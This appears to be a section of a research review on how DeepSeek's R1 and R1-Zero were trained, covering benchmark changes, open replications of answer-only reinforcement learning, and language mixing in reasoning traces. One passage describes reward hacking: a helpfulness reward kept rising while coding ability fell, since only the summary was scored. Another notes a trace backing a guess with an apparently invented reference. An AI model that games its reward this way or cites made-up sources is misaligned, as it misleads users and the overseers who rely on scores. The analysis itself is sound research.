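The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most informative here. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems lowered the base model's IFEval score from 58.6 to 46.6, but when DeepSeek applied much the same training to Dev1, the score went from 71.7 to 72.0. So verifiable rewards don't necessarily damage instruction following. They may do so only when the model has not first learned a settled way of answering. However, Dev2's training also included the language reward, and R1-Zero's allowed longer responses, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

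The 800,000 examples added another 6.1 points. Guo and colleagues credit R1's instruction following partly to the instruction data in this set and partly to similar data in the final reinforcement learning stage, so the preference rewards can't account for all of that stage's 5.2-point gain. V3's score of 86.1 was still higher than R1's.

R1 still relied on human judgment to learn to follow instructions. People edited and checked training examples, and V3, which had gone through preference training, wrote many of them. But R1 did not need a preference reward of its own for most of its gain in instruction following.

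### Credit for pleasing a judge

The pattern is different on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. R1 scored 62.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, with 25.5 of those points coming from the last stage and 25.4 from the cold start. On Arena-Hard, R1 scored 38.7 points higher, with 16.7 coming from the last stage and 23.4 from the cold start.

Part of the cold start's contribution was teaching the model to write out its solution. The cold-start examples ended with a written solution, so Dev1 gave the judge one to read, where R1-Zero often gave only the answer. A few thousand examples were enough to teach this, and it hardly requires detailed knowledge of human preferences.

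The jump in the last stage probably comes mostly from the preference rewards. The earlier round of reinforcement learning, which had no preference reward, raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points and lowered Arena-Hard by 3.8, so more practice on reasoning problems is an unlikely cause. However, the last stage began with 1,300 steps that had no preference reward, and then added general requests and preference rewards together. None of the five checkpoints comes from step 1,300, so we can't separate the gains made before that point from those made after it.

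The gain also overstates the improvement in the answers, because the preference labels came from Arena-Hard's own judging prompt. The test used a different judge, but language models may share preferences that people don't have.

On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models and vote for the better one, R1 tied for first place in the style-corrected ranking on January 24, 2025, with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini. People evidently liked R1's answers, but the site did not rank Dev3, so we can't tell from the votes how much of R1's appeal came from the last stage.

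None of the tests in the table measthe fault that DeepSeek most wanted to fix, which was that people had trouble following the reasoning traces. The pipeline did make the traces more orderly. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 consistently defines the problem, breaks it down, and then reconsiders its solution several times. But they also found that R1 often returned to approaches it had already examined, and that it sometimes produced nonsensical text when the input or the trace became very long.

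### Where R1-Zero stayed ahead

R1-Zero still scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8 against 71.5) and on CNMO (88.1 against 78.8). DeepSeek marks the GPQA score as statistically significant. These results are the best support in the paper for the idea that reasoning in a human style reduces capability.

The preference rewards can't have caused either gap, because both existed before DeepSeek introduced those rewards. Dev3 scored 71.2 on GPQA and 77.3 on CNMO, and R1 did slightly better on both. Every score in the table rose during the last stage. One exception outside the table is C-SimpleQA, a test of factual questions in Chinese, on which R1 scored 63.7 and R1-Zero 66.4. According to the first version of the paper, R1 scored lower because safety training taught it to refuse some questions, and it would have scored over 70 without those refusals.

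The readable style of the examples is one possible cause of the other two gaps, but there are several other possible causes. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and for the last 2,200 it could write responses of up to 65,536 tokens, twice the limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. The reward for using one language slightly reduced performance. Only about 10,000 of the 800,000 examples were on science, which could have lowered R1's score on GPQA in particular.

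The mathematics results are also mixed. R1 scored 9 points lower than R1-Zero on CNMO, but 2 points higher on AIME and 1 point higher on MATH-500. If human-styled traces limited reasoning in general, R1 should have scored lower on all three.

### Why the preference rewards came last

DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to 400 of the 1,700 steps because longer training on them led to what Guo and colleagues call reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in its reward. When they trained a model with the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

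DeepSeek's reward setup helps explain the result. The helpfulness model scored only the summary, so GRPO would have reinforced a careless trace whenever an attractive summary followed it. DeepSeek had also trained this model on general requests, which gave it little basis for telling good code from bad. Over enough steps, training could gradually remove careful reasoning that no longer affected the score.

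The experiment is better evidence of lost capability than of exploitation, because Guo and colleagues compared the reward with coding performance and did not report whether people liked the later answers less. If people had liked them more, the fall in coding performance would be an alignment tax like InstructGPT's. The remedies were also similar, in that OpenAI mixed in pretraining text, while DeepSeek mixed in problems with verifiable rewards and stopped early. R1's Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 over the last stage, so the other training more than made up for any damage the 400 steps did to its coding.

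An outside researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* says reward-based training suits mathematics and code because their answers can be verified, while what people like to read is subjective. Guo and colleagues similarly consider reinforcement learning necessary for discovering good reasoning and supervised fine-tuning necessary for tasks such as creative writing.

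Human labels might not have solved the problem. V3's labels may have had biases that human labels would not, and DeepSeek did not compare the two. But the reward models in Bai and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, learned from human preferences and failed in a similar way. The weakness comes from optimising hard against any learned estimate of what people want, whoever supplied the labels.

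## Repeating the R1-Zero training on other base models

R1-Zero was a single model, and nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect its training data. By March 2025 several groups had tried the same kind of training on base models that anyone can download, and in 2026 a group in China repeated it on a larger model than DeepSeek's. Almost all of these attempts reproduced R1-Zero's gains in mathematics. It is harder to tell whether they reproduced its faults, because most of the groups measured little except accuracy.

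### The main runs

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They used 129,000 problems in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, leaving out proofs and multiple-choice questions because their program could not grade them reliably. They rewarded only correct final answers, not formatting, and did not penalize a model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

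DeepSeek had also tried R1-Zero-style training on Qwen2.5 32B, so the two results are directly comparable. DeepSeek's version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, and Hu and colleagues' version scored 48.1% and 55.5%. Hu and colleagues needed a tenth as many training steps, but each step used 8,192 responses, 16 times as many as in R1-Zero's main run, so they may not have used less compute.

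Their model also did well outside mathematics. It scored 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, compared with 55.1% for the base model and 69.2% for Alibaba's chat version of it.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether the method depends on Qwen. They trained ten base models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek on only about 8,000 problems each, again rewarding nothing but correct answers. The average score on six mathematics tests rose for all ten. Llama 3.1 8B went from 10.6% to 22.0%, Mistral Small 24B from 27.6% to 49.6%, and Qwen2.5 32B from 45.9% to 61.9%.

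The training can take little compute. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and it scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. That is 13 of 30 problems, and with so few problems, luck affects the score. Zeng and colleagues' version of the same model scored 40.0% with one attempt per problem, but averaged 24.0% over 32 attempts.

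Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these runs in *Ring-Zero*. They started from a base model with a trillion parameters and, like DeepSeek, rewarded correct answers and the use of tags. After this first stage the model scored 84.2% on AIME 2026, while a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family reached only 65.3%. Further stages raised the large model's score to 92.5%, a few points below the best chat models of the time, but these stages included fine-tuning on the model's own traces and, for harder problems, using a language model to compare answers with the reference.

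| Run | Base model | Problems | AIME 2024 | Usability measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | 129,000 | 48.1% | None |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, one of ten | About 8,000 | 27.2% | IFEval |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH, levels 3 to 5 | 43.3% | None |
| Tang and colleagues, first stage | Ling-2.5 1T | Not stated | 89.1% | Readability, judged by a model |

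The first two rows start from the same base model. More problems and longer training probably explain most of the 21-point difference between them.

### Runs that failed

Training straight from a base model can also collapse. When Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral 7B hard contest problems, it produced so few correct answers that training had little to reinforce. Its responses grew longer and its accuracy did not improve. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they deducted a point for every answer outside the required box, because the penalty fell on many correct solutions. Both models improved with easier problems and no penalty.

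In larger models, training can fail because the program that generates the responses and the program that computes the updates assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. In trials on the 104-billion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues found that these differences built up until training collapsed, within about 800 steps. Training also failed when they removed the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, although Hu and colleagues had got their best results without one. The results probably differ because Tang and colleagues used an algorithm that strengthens improbable tokens more aggressively, which speeds up learning but magnifies small errors.

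Batches can also shrink as training goes on, because the model always gets more of the questions right, and those questions provide no training signal in GRPO. For Olmo 3, including the RL-Zero versions trained from its base model, Ettinger and colleagues kept drawing new questions until each batch was full of ones that did provide a signal, which made training much more stable.

Longer tasks add further difficulties. In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to turn a written planning problem into working code, with at most eight turns for testing, revising and answering. Most of the reward depends on the result of the final code, so a weak model may go a long time without earning it.

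The known remedies are easier problems, looser format rules, fuller batches and more careful arithmetic. None of them requires human feedback.

### Starting from a fine-tuned model

Zeng and colleagues found that a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning led to worse results, even though it teaches the model to answer questions and stop. They fine-tuned Mistral Small 24B on a general collection of example answers for different lengths of time, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning.

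| Fine-tuning steps before reinforcement learning | Average on six mathematics tests afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6% |
| 10 | 48.2% |
| 20 | 44.6% |
| 200 | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 34.4% |
| 4,000 | 34.0% |

The fine-tuned versions also checked their work less often. Each score is the best that version reached within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Fine-tuning on short mathematics solutions had a similar effect to fine-tuning on the general examples, which suggests that the model had learned to answer briefly and then explored less.

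Fine-tuning affects other models differently. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models at Meta for *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. Adding fine-tuning examples did not change the Qwen3 model's final accuracy, and repeating the same examples lowered it. A Mistral model ended up better with more examples, but that run started from a chat version that had already been tuned.

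The kind of fine-tuning examples seems to matter more than whether the model is fine-tuned. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their trillion-parameter base model on long traces from its own first stage, which raised its AIME 2026 score from 84.2% to 88.1%. Reinforcement learning then improved the score further. The 104-billion-parameter model scored 78.0% after imitating the large model's traces, 13 points more than after its own reinforcement learning.

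Preference training before reinforcement learning didn't hurt the results either. Ettinger and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to two versions of Olmo 3 7B. The fine-tuned version then averaged 71.9% across ten tests, and the version that also had preference training averaged 74.1%, though they ran each test only once. Each preference pair contained one answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so nobody had to judge which was better. Further fine-tuning on the larger model's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, so the benefit came from the contrast within each pair.

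### What the base models already contained

These runs show what a model can learn without human feedback only if the base model had not already learned from the results of human feedback, which is doubtful for Qwen2.5. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text, and it classed every Qwen2.5 response as an answer.

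Alibaba included question-and-answer data from chat models in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba joined each question and its answer into a single text, which would amount to a form of supervised fine-tuning. This would also explain why Hu and colleagues' base model used the required format before they had rewarded it for anything, which surprised them.

A badly chosen template can make training look more effective than it is. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B averaged 33.1% on five tests without a template and 7.9% with R1-Zero's template. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% in either case, a gain of about 7 points from the first score and 32 from the second. Much of the larger gain came from recovering ability that the template had suppressed.

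DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, was the least inclined of the tested models to answer without a template, so it was closer to a pure text predictor than the others. Even so, it produced reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning. In one response, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking" and started again. R1-Zero writes such phrases more often, but Liu and colleagues found that responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

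Some of this style comes from ordinary human writing, and the model didn't need training on chat transcripts to learn it. The trillion-parameter model's traces include "brain fart", "nailed it" and mild swearing, which Tang and colleagues attribute to internet forums.

Contamination can't explain everything, because the method also worked on models that showed few signs of it. In Mistral Small 24B, the share of responses in which GPT-4o detected checking or backtracking rose from almost nothing to about half. The share changed little in Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, which checked or backtracked from the start. But weak pretraining limits the result. Llama 3.2 3B gained very little from reinforcement learning until Liu and colleagues pretrained it further on mathematical text.

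### New ability or likelier answers

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

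Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 1% of the time, and after training it always solves A and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 25.5% to 50%. With 100 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 63% chance of solving B, for an average of 82%, while the trained model stays at 50%.

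Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several model families in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. The base models could also already generate the trained models' lines of reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve, whereas imitating a stronger model can add something new.

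Zeng and colleagues had reported the opposite a month earlier. On two competition benchmarks, their trained Mistral Small 24B beat its base model by 13 to 30 points at every number of attempts (k) up to 128. This is good evidence that training did more than reshuffle the model's most likely answers. But part of the lead may come from the trained model having learned to finish its answers, and the base model may catch up with more than 128 attempts.

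Later replies also argue that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. *ProRL* (2025) makes this case for prolonged training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training that follows a curriculum.

Tang and colleagues measured pass@1024 during training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept improving. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. But they also write that reinforcement learning cannot invent concepts missing from the pretraining text, which they regard as a rigid upper bound. Discovery here means using abilities that had been dormant, so their view is close to that of Yue and colleagues. Much of the dispute is about whether a model already has an ability if it would find a solution only once in many thousands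 of attempts.

Guessing also raises scores when k is very large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's high score at that point is weak evidence of reasoning unless someone reads the solutions.

Under either account, someone who asks a question once benefits from the higher pass@1, and human feedback is not necessary. The ability comes from pretraining text, which people mostly wrote, and training against the answer key either makes the model use that ability reliably or extends it.

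### Instruction following and readability

Zeng and colleagues are the only group in the table above to report instruction-following scores. R1-Zero lost 12 points on IFEval during training, but all ten of their models gained 3 to 9 points. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
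| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 13.5 | 21.8 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 25.1 | 28.7 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 17.4 | 23.5 | 31.7 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.3 | 25.9 | 38.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 24.6 | 31.2 | 62.7 | 82.5 |

The MMLU scores help explain the gains. Mistral Small 24B can't have learned law and medicine from 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score before training was close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it must already have contained the knowledge to answer many of the questions but failed to give the answers in a form the scoring accepted. The IFEval gains probably have the same cause, since a model that answers the request and then stops will satisfy a few more constraints. R1-Zero's base model scored 58.6 on IFEval, so its score had further to fall.

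The scores after training are still very low. The chat version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 81.9 on IFEval in Ettinger and colleagues' tests. Scoring rules may differ between the two papers, but hardly enough to explain a 50-point gap.

A higher IFEval score doesn't guarantee a better assistant. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Olmo 3 on IFEval-style constraints alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. They avoided this by mixing in other tasks, including general requests scored by a language model. Even so, the last round of reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model raised its AIME 2024 score from 35.2% to 67.8% and lowered its AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8.

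Zeng and colleagues paid less attention to readability than to instruction following. Mistral 7B's average mathematics score rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, but when they looked into its erratic response lengths, they found gibberish in a mixture of languages. R1-Zero's language mixing was not unique to DeepSeek, but these runs don't establish how common the problem is, because Zeng and colleagues did not count how often it happened in any of the ten models.

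Tang and colleagues also got garbled text, which they traced to their format rule. When the rule covered only the tags around the reasoning, the 104-billion-parameter model added endless nonsense after its answer. The nonsense disappeared when they also required a closing tag and an immediate stop. Response length was harder to control. During the first stage, responses kept growing even on easy problems that the model already solved, and doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but increased reward only marginally.

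They attribute the growth to a training rule that gives long responses more weight. Liu and colleagues found a different bias in the original GRPO, which divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore receives a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens does, which encourages longer wrong answers. Removing the division made wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy, so at least some of the extra length in these models' responses is an unintended effect of the algorithm.

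The trillion-parameter model produced the most encouraging results on readability. It divided its reasoning into numbered steps when prompted only to reason step by step, whereas the smaller model had needed a special reward for this. When a language model compared traces on 90 AIME problems, it preferred the trillion-parameter model's traces to those of four strong open models in most cases. But no person rated the traces, and the comparison covered only contest mathematics. The later training had also favoured short traces and cut passages that the model classed as redundant, which may explain part of the result.

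Neat reasoning steps can also mislead. In one published trace, the model counts triangles in a grid, switches to an educated guess, and then supports the guess with a reference it supposedly found, though Tang and colleagues describe no search tool.

The only evidence on ordinary requests is the comparison of Olmo 3 stories described earlier, in which the RL-Zero versions did about as well as their base model. No group in the table asked people to use its model for writing, advice or conversation. The effect of R1-Zero-style training is also hard to isolate, because a base model already trained on chat transcripts will seem easier to use afterward than one that wasn't. This applies to Olmo 3 too, because its midtraining data included instructions.

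## Experiments on language mixing

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied how often models mix English and Chinese, as R1-Zero did, and whether mixing helps. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, they counted the switches between the two languages in ten models, then tried to prevent switching in one.

### Counting the switches

The researchers used MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, in English and Chinese. Formulas look the same in both languages, so their program first removed formulas, digits, operators and Greek letters. It also ignored single letters, function names such as "sin", and groups of two or three capitals, which usually name points in a diagram. It then divided the remaining text into runs of Chinese characters or Latin letters and counted a switch wherever the script changed.

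The table shows the results for Chinese prompts. The two QwQ models are reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with mixing | Switches per problem | Tokens in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Fine-tuning, preference training | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
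| QwQ-32B | Includes verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning, preference training | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | Verifiable rewards only | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | Includes verifiable rewards | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

On English prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on only 0.6% of problems, and R1-Zero and R1 never did. Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, which mixed languages on 32.2% of Chinese prompts, but they disregard this figure because the model rambled and often failed to stop.

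The 77.4% figure overstates the problem because a response counts as mixed if it contains even one English word. In the published examples, much of the English consists of technical terms such as "polynomial long division", asides such as "wait a minute", and the closing heading "Final Answer". More disruptively, the model sometimes stopped using Chinese altogether when it got stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

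R1 mixed languages on more problems than R1-Zero, the reverse of what DeepSeek's account would suggest, since R1 was rewarded for keeping its trace in one language. Li and colleagues suggest that this may come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. An English word with a 20% chance of coming next would appear one time in five under ordinary sampling, but never under greedy decoding if another word is more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that greedy decoding makes long reasoning more repetitive and gives results that vary a lot between checkpoints.

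Which model mixes languages more also depends on the measure. R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language than R1 did. When they mixed languages, R1-Zero switched about twice per response and R1 about 16 times. Apparently, R1-Zero wrote longer passages in the other language, while R1 scattered words from it. Someone who reads only Chinese would probably find R1's mixing easier to follow, although it occurs in more responses.

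### What causes it

Li and colleagues conclude that training on verifiable rewards triggers language mixing. They call this claim preliminary because the models differ in other ways. They also conclude that fine-tuning and preference training suppress mixing, because example answers are mostly in one language and raters favour answers in one language. R1-Zero, the only model in the table trained on verifiable rewards alone, mixed languages on fewer problems than the Qwen base model.

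They also measured language mixing at successive checkpoints from other researchers' GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already been fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The share of mixed responses to English problems rose from 25% at the start to 66% after 400 steps and 100% after 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored higher than the rest, so GRPO would have reinforced them.

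This evidence is limited. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint's figure probably comes from only 64 responses. Oddly, a quarter of the responses to English problems mixed languages at the start, although two larger models distilled from R1 never did so on English prompts.

Better evidence comes from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a later version of the *Cross-lingual Collapse* study. It describes training small chat models with GRPO on school mathematics problems in five languages. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose by 17 points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its responses fell from 83% to 0.3%. The same model hardly changed language when trained on Chinese or Japanese problems, probably because its pretraining included much more text in those languages.

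English traces reached the right answer more often, so GRPO reinforced them. When the researchers limited sampling during training to the more probable tokens, the model's responses stayed about 82% Ukrainian, but its accuracy reached only 64.2%.

Harder problems strengthen the effect. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still wrote 94% Korean after 2,000 training steps on school problems, but only 14.5% when the training set also included harder problems.

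Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in finished models. They tested questions in 15 languages and saw the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Mixing also increased with the number of characters in a logic puzzle, and from school to college level in mathematics and science. The final answers mostly stayed in the user's language. Wang and colleagues did not have the resources to test R1-Zero.

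Models can also learn to mix languages by imitation. Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the languages in a trace, which is zero if every line is in the same language. Averaged over six languages, the entropy was 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 0.23 for the version DeepSeek fine-tuned on examples it had made for R1. DeepSeek had removed mixed-language traces from the reasoning examples, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples were mostly in English and Chinese and that this made the model rely on them when it reasoned in other languages.

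Missing human feedback can't fully explain language mixing. The models that switched from Ukrainian to English were chat models that had already had preference training, and Alibaba built QwQ-32B on a chat model too. Later training on correct answers could undo whatever preference training had taught these models about staying in one language.

### Forbidding the second language

To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English words when it answered Chinese prompts. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of 500 problems. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

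On Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam, the same restriction improved accuracy. Li and colleagues explain that the model had probably seen such questions mostly in Chinese, so switching to English lowered its accuracy. Without the restriction, it solved 87.7% of the Gaokao questions in Chinese and 84.3% in English. On MATH500, it did slightly better in English, solving 92.6% against 90.6% in Chinese.

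These scores suggest that the choice of language matters more than mixing. QwQ-32B-Preview did better on English prompts, where it almost never mixed languages, than on Chinese prompts, where it mixed them constantly. The gap was wider on AIME 2024, where it solved 16 of the 30 problems in English and 11 in Chinese.

The restriction itself may also reduce accuracy. If the model is prevented from writing "undefined", it has to use a less probable wording, and the rest of the trace follows from that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for some of the loss. Blocking equally probable Chinese words at the same rate would test this. If accuracy fell as much, the loss would come from the blocking rather than the lack of English. A model trained to reason only in Chinese might also lose less accuracy than one suddenly restricted to it.

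Wang and colleagues had three models distilled from R1 solve logic puzzles while blocked from using entire writing systems. On Chinese questions, the models did about as well when limited to Chinese characters as when unrestricted. So blocking English doesn't always hurt performance, though logic puzzles need fewer technical terms than mathematics does.

On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions, the models did worst when restricted to the script of the question and much better when restricted to Latin letters or Chinese characters. In Hindi, Latin letters raised accuracy by 44 to 115% relative to the unrestricted models or the native script, depending on the model. But allowing both Latin letters and Chinese characters was no better than allowing just one, which counts against the idea that mixing itself helps. The models seem to benefit from reasoning in a language they know well.

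### Choosing when to switch

Some individual switches might help even if mixing doesn't help on average. Li and colleagues tested this by generating each response twice, once with the switch and once without. They called a switch beneficial if only the response with it was correct, and harmful if only the response without it was. Of 2,670 natural and forced switches on the Gaokao questions, 382 were beneficial, 268 were harmful and the rest made no difference to correctness. Some of these effects may have nothing to do with language, since almost any change of wording early in a long trace can alter the answer.

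They then trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations, to predict which switches would help. During generation, the probe blocked switches it classed as harmful and forced ones it classed as beneficial. Accuracy rose by 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze and 1.62 points on MATH500, averaged over five random divisions of the problems into training and test sets.

The average gain on Gaokao was less than one question. Each test set held about a fifth of the 118 questions, so one question was worth about 4 points. The standard deviation was 2.12 points. A separate score for the usefulness of the probe's decisions was almost exactly zero on these questions. The MATH500 result comes from larger test sets, but the gain is still fewer than two extra problems in 100. Li and colleagues call language mixing a deliberate strategy, but it is too early to say so.

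### Comparing mixed and unmixed traces

Other researchers have checked whether mixed traces tend to be correct. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that, on logic puzzles, responses containing certain words from other languages generally scored lower. *x1* (2026), which describes a model trained to choose its reasoning language, reports slightly better results when the model mixed languages more than its original version did. Simple comparisons like these are hard to interpret because models mix languages more on hard problems, which they also get wrong more often.

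Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models in 18 languages and measured how often each trace switched language from one token to the next. They used a statistical model to account for differences between models, languages and questions, and found that more frequent switching had no significant effect on accuracy.

They then fine-tuned three models in 120 different ways and analysed 80,532 responses from the original and fine-tuned versions. In this larger set, traces that switched languages more frequently were more likely to end in a wrong answer, while traces with a more even balance between languages were more likely to end in a correct one. Both can be true because a trace can be half Hindi and half English but switch only once. Traces written mainly in English had about 54% higher odds of a correct answer than traces written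 mainly in the language of the question. Traces in which the foreign words had the right meaning also did better, while traces that merely read smoothly did slightly worse.

These are correlations, but they fit the other evidence that a model gains from reasoning in a language it knows well and gains little from scattered foreign words. Lin and Jurgens also found that fine-tuning on plain translation, with no reasoning examples, raised accuracy by 1.7 points in languages with little available text.

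A designed mixture of two languages can work better than either language alone. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares models trained to reason in English, in Korean, or in English with names, quotations and key terms left in Korean. Models trained on the mixture scored highest in most cases. They learned it from examples designed to preserve the meaning of the Korean question, so the result is not evidence that mixing is useful when it arises during reinforcement learning.

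### DeepSeek's language consistency reward

R1's reward for keeping to one language is a simple proportion:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning trace)

DeepSeek added this number to the other rewards. A program computes it without human raters, but DeepSeek introduced it because people find traces in one language easier to read.

In GRPO, the effect of this reward depends on how hard the question is. Suppose all 16 responses to an easy question are correct, and half of them contain 4% foreign words. Their language rewards are 1.00 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training then strongly discourages even slight mixing. On a hard question that only some responses get right, a correct answer adds 1 to the reward while 4% foreign words subtract only 0.04, so the advantages depend almost entirely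 on correctness.

A trace written entirely in the wrong language loses one point, the same as a wrong answer. The reward should therefore prevent complete changes of language but allow a few foreign words on hard problems. This fits Li and colleagues' counts for R1, which often switched languages but wrote very little in the other language.

To measure how the language consistency reward affects performance, DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already distilled from R1 and trained it with and without the reward. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward but remained stable with it. The model trained with the reward scored about the same as the other on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

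The experiment that found this small loss in performance used neither R1-Zero nor R1. Its model had about a hundredth as many parameters as R1-Zero and had already been trained on DeepSeek's filtered, readable traces. Even so, people often cite the result as the loss from making R1-Zero readable, and Li and colleagues describe it as a result about R1 itself. The loss for R1-Zero could be larger or smaller. Measuring it would take two training runs from DeepSeek-V3-Base that differ only in this reward.

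The reward also covers just one part of readability, since confused or garbled text in a single language still gets full marks.

### Reasoning in the user's language

In the Ukrainian experiment described in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, a language reward like DeepSeek's almost completely prevented the switch to English, but accuracy rose less than without it. Training on problems in four languages at once restored Ukrainian to about 80% of the words but lowered accuracy from 70.9% to 63.5%.

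The French company Mistral used a milder version for its first reasoning model, as *Magistral* (2025) explains. In early experiments without it, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral then translated a tenth of its training problems into six other languages and gave a bonus of 0.1 when the problem, the trace and the answer were all in the same language, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. After this training, the model reliably reasoned in the user's language, including languages outside those six.

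On AIME 2024, Magistral Medium scored 73.6% in English, 69.3% in Spanish, 68.5% in French and 63.7% in Chinese. The gap of 4 to 10 points between English and the other languages amounts to one to three problems. Mistral suggests that having to reason in the user's language may be responsible, but the model it started from had a similar gap. The bonus for doing so also applied to English problems, so these scores don't show how much it lowered accuracy.

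Forcing a trained model to change its reasoning language lowers accuracy more. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open reasoning models in 11 languages. Asking a model to reason in a particular language often failed. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 reasoned in English almost every time they asked for French. They then began each reasoning trace with a sentence in the requested language saying that the model would think in that language. The table shows the effect on the same model.

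| Test | Requested language used, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

Accuracy fell by a third on AIME but rose slightly on school mathematics, where the model usually used the requested language anyway. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then used the requested language more often but still lost accuracy.

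*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) also reports that models reason less well in other languages than in English, especially on long mathematical tasks. Part of the problem is a shortage of good examples. Fine-tuning on English traces translated into the target language worked better than fine-tuning on traces large models wrote in that language.

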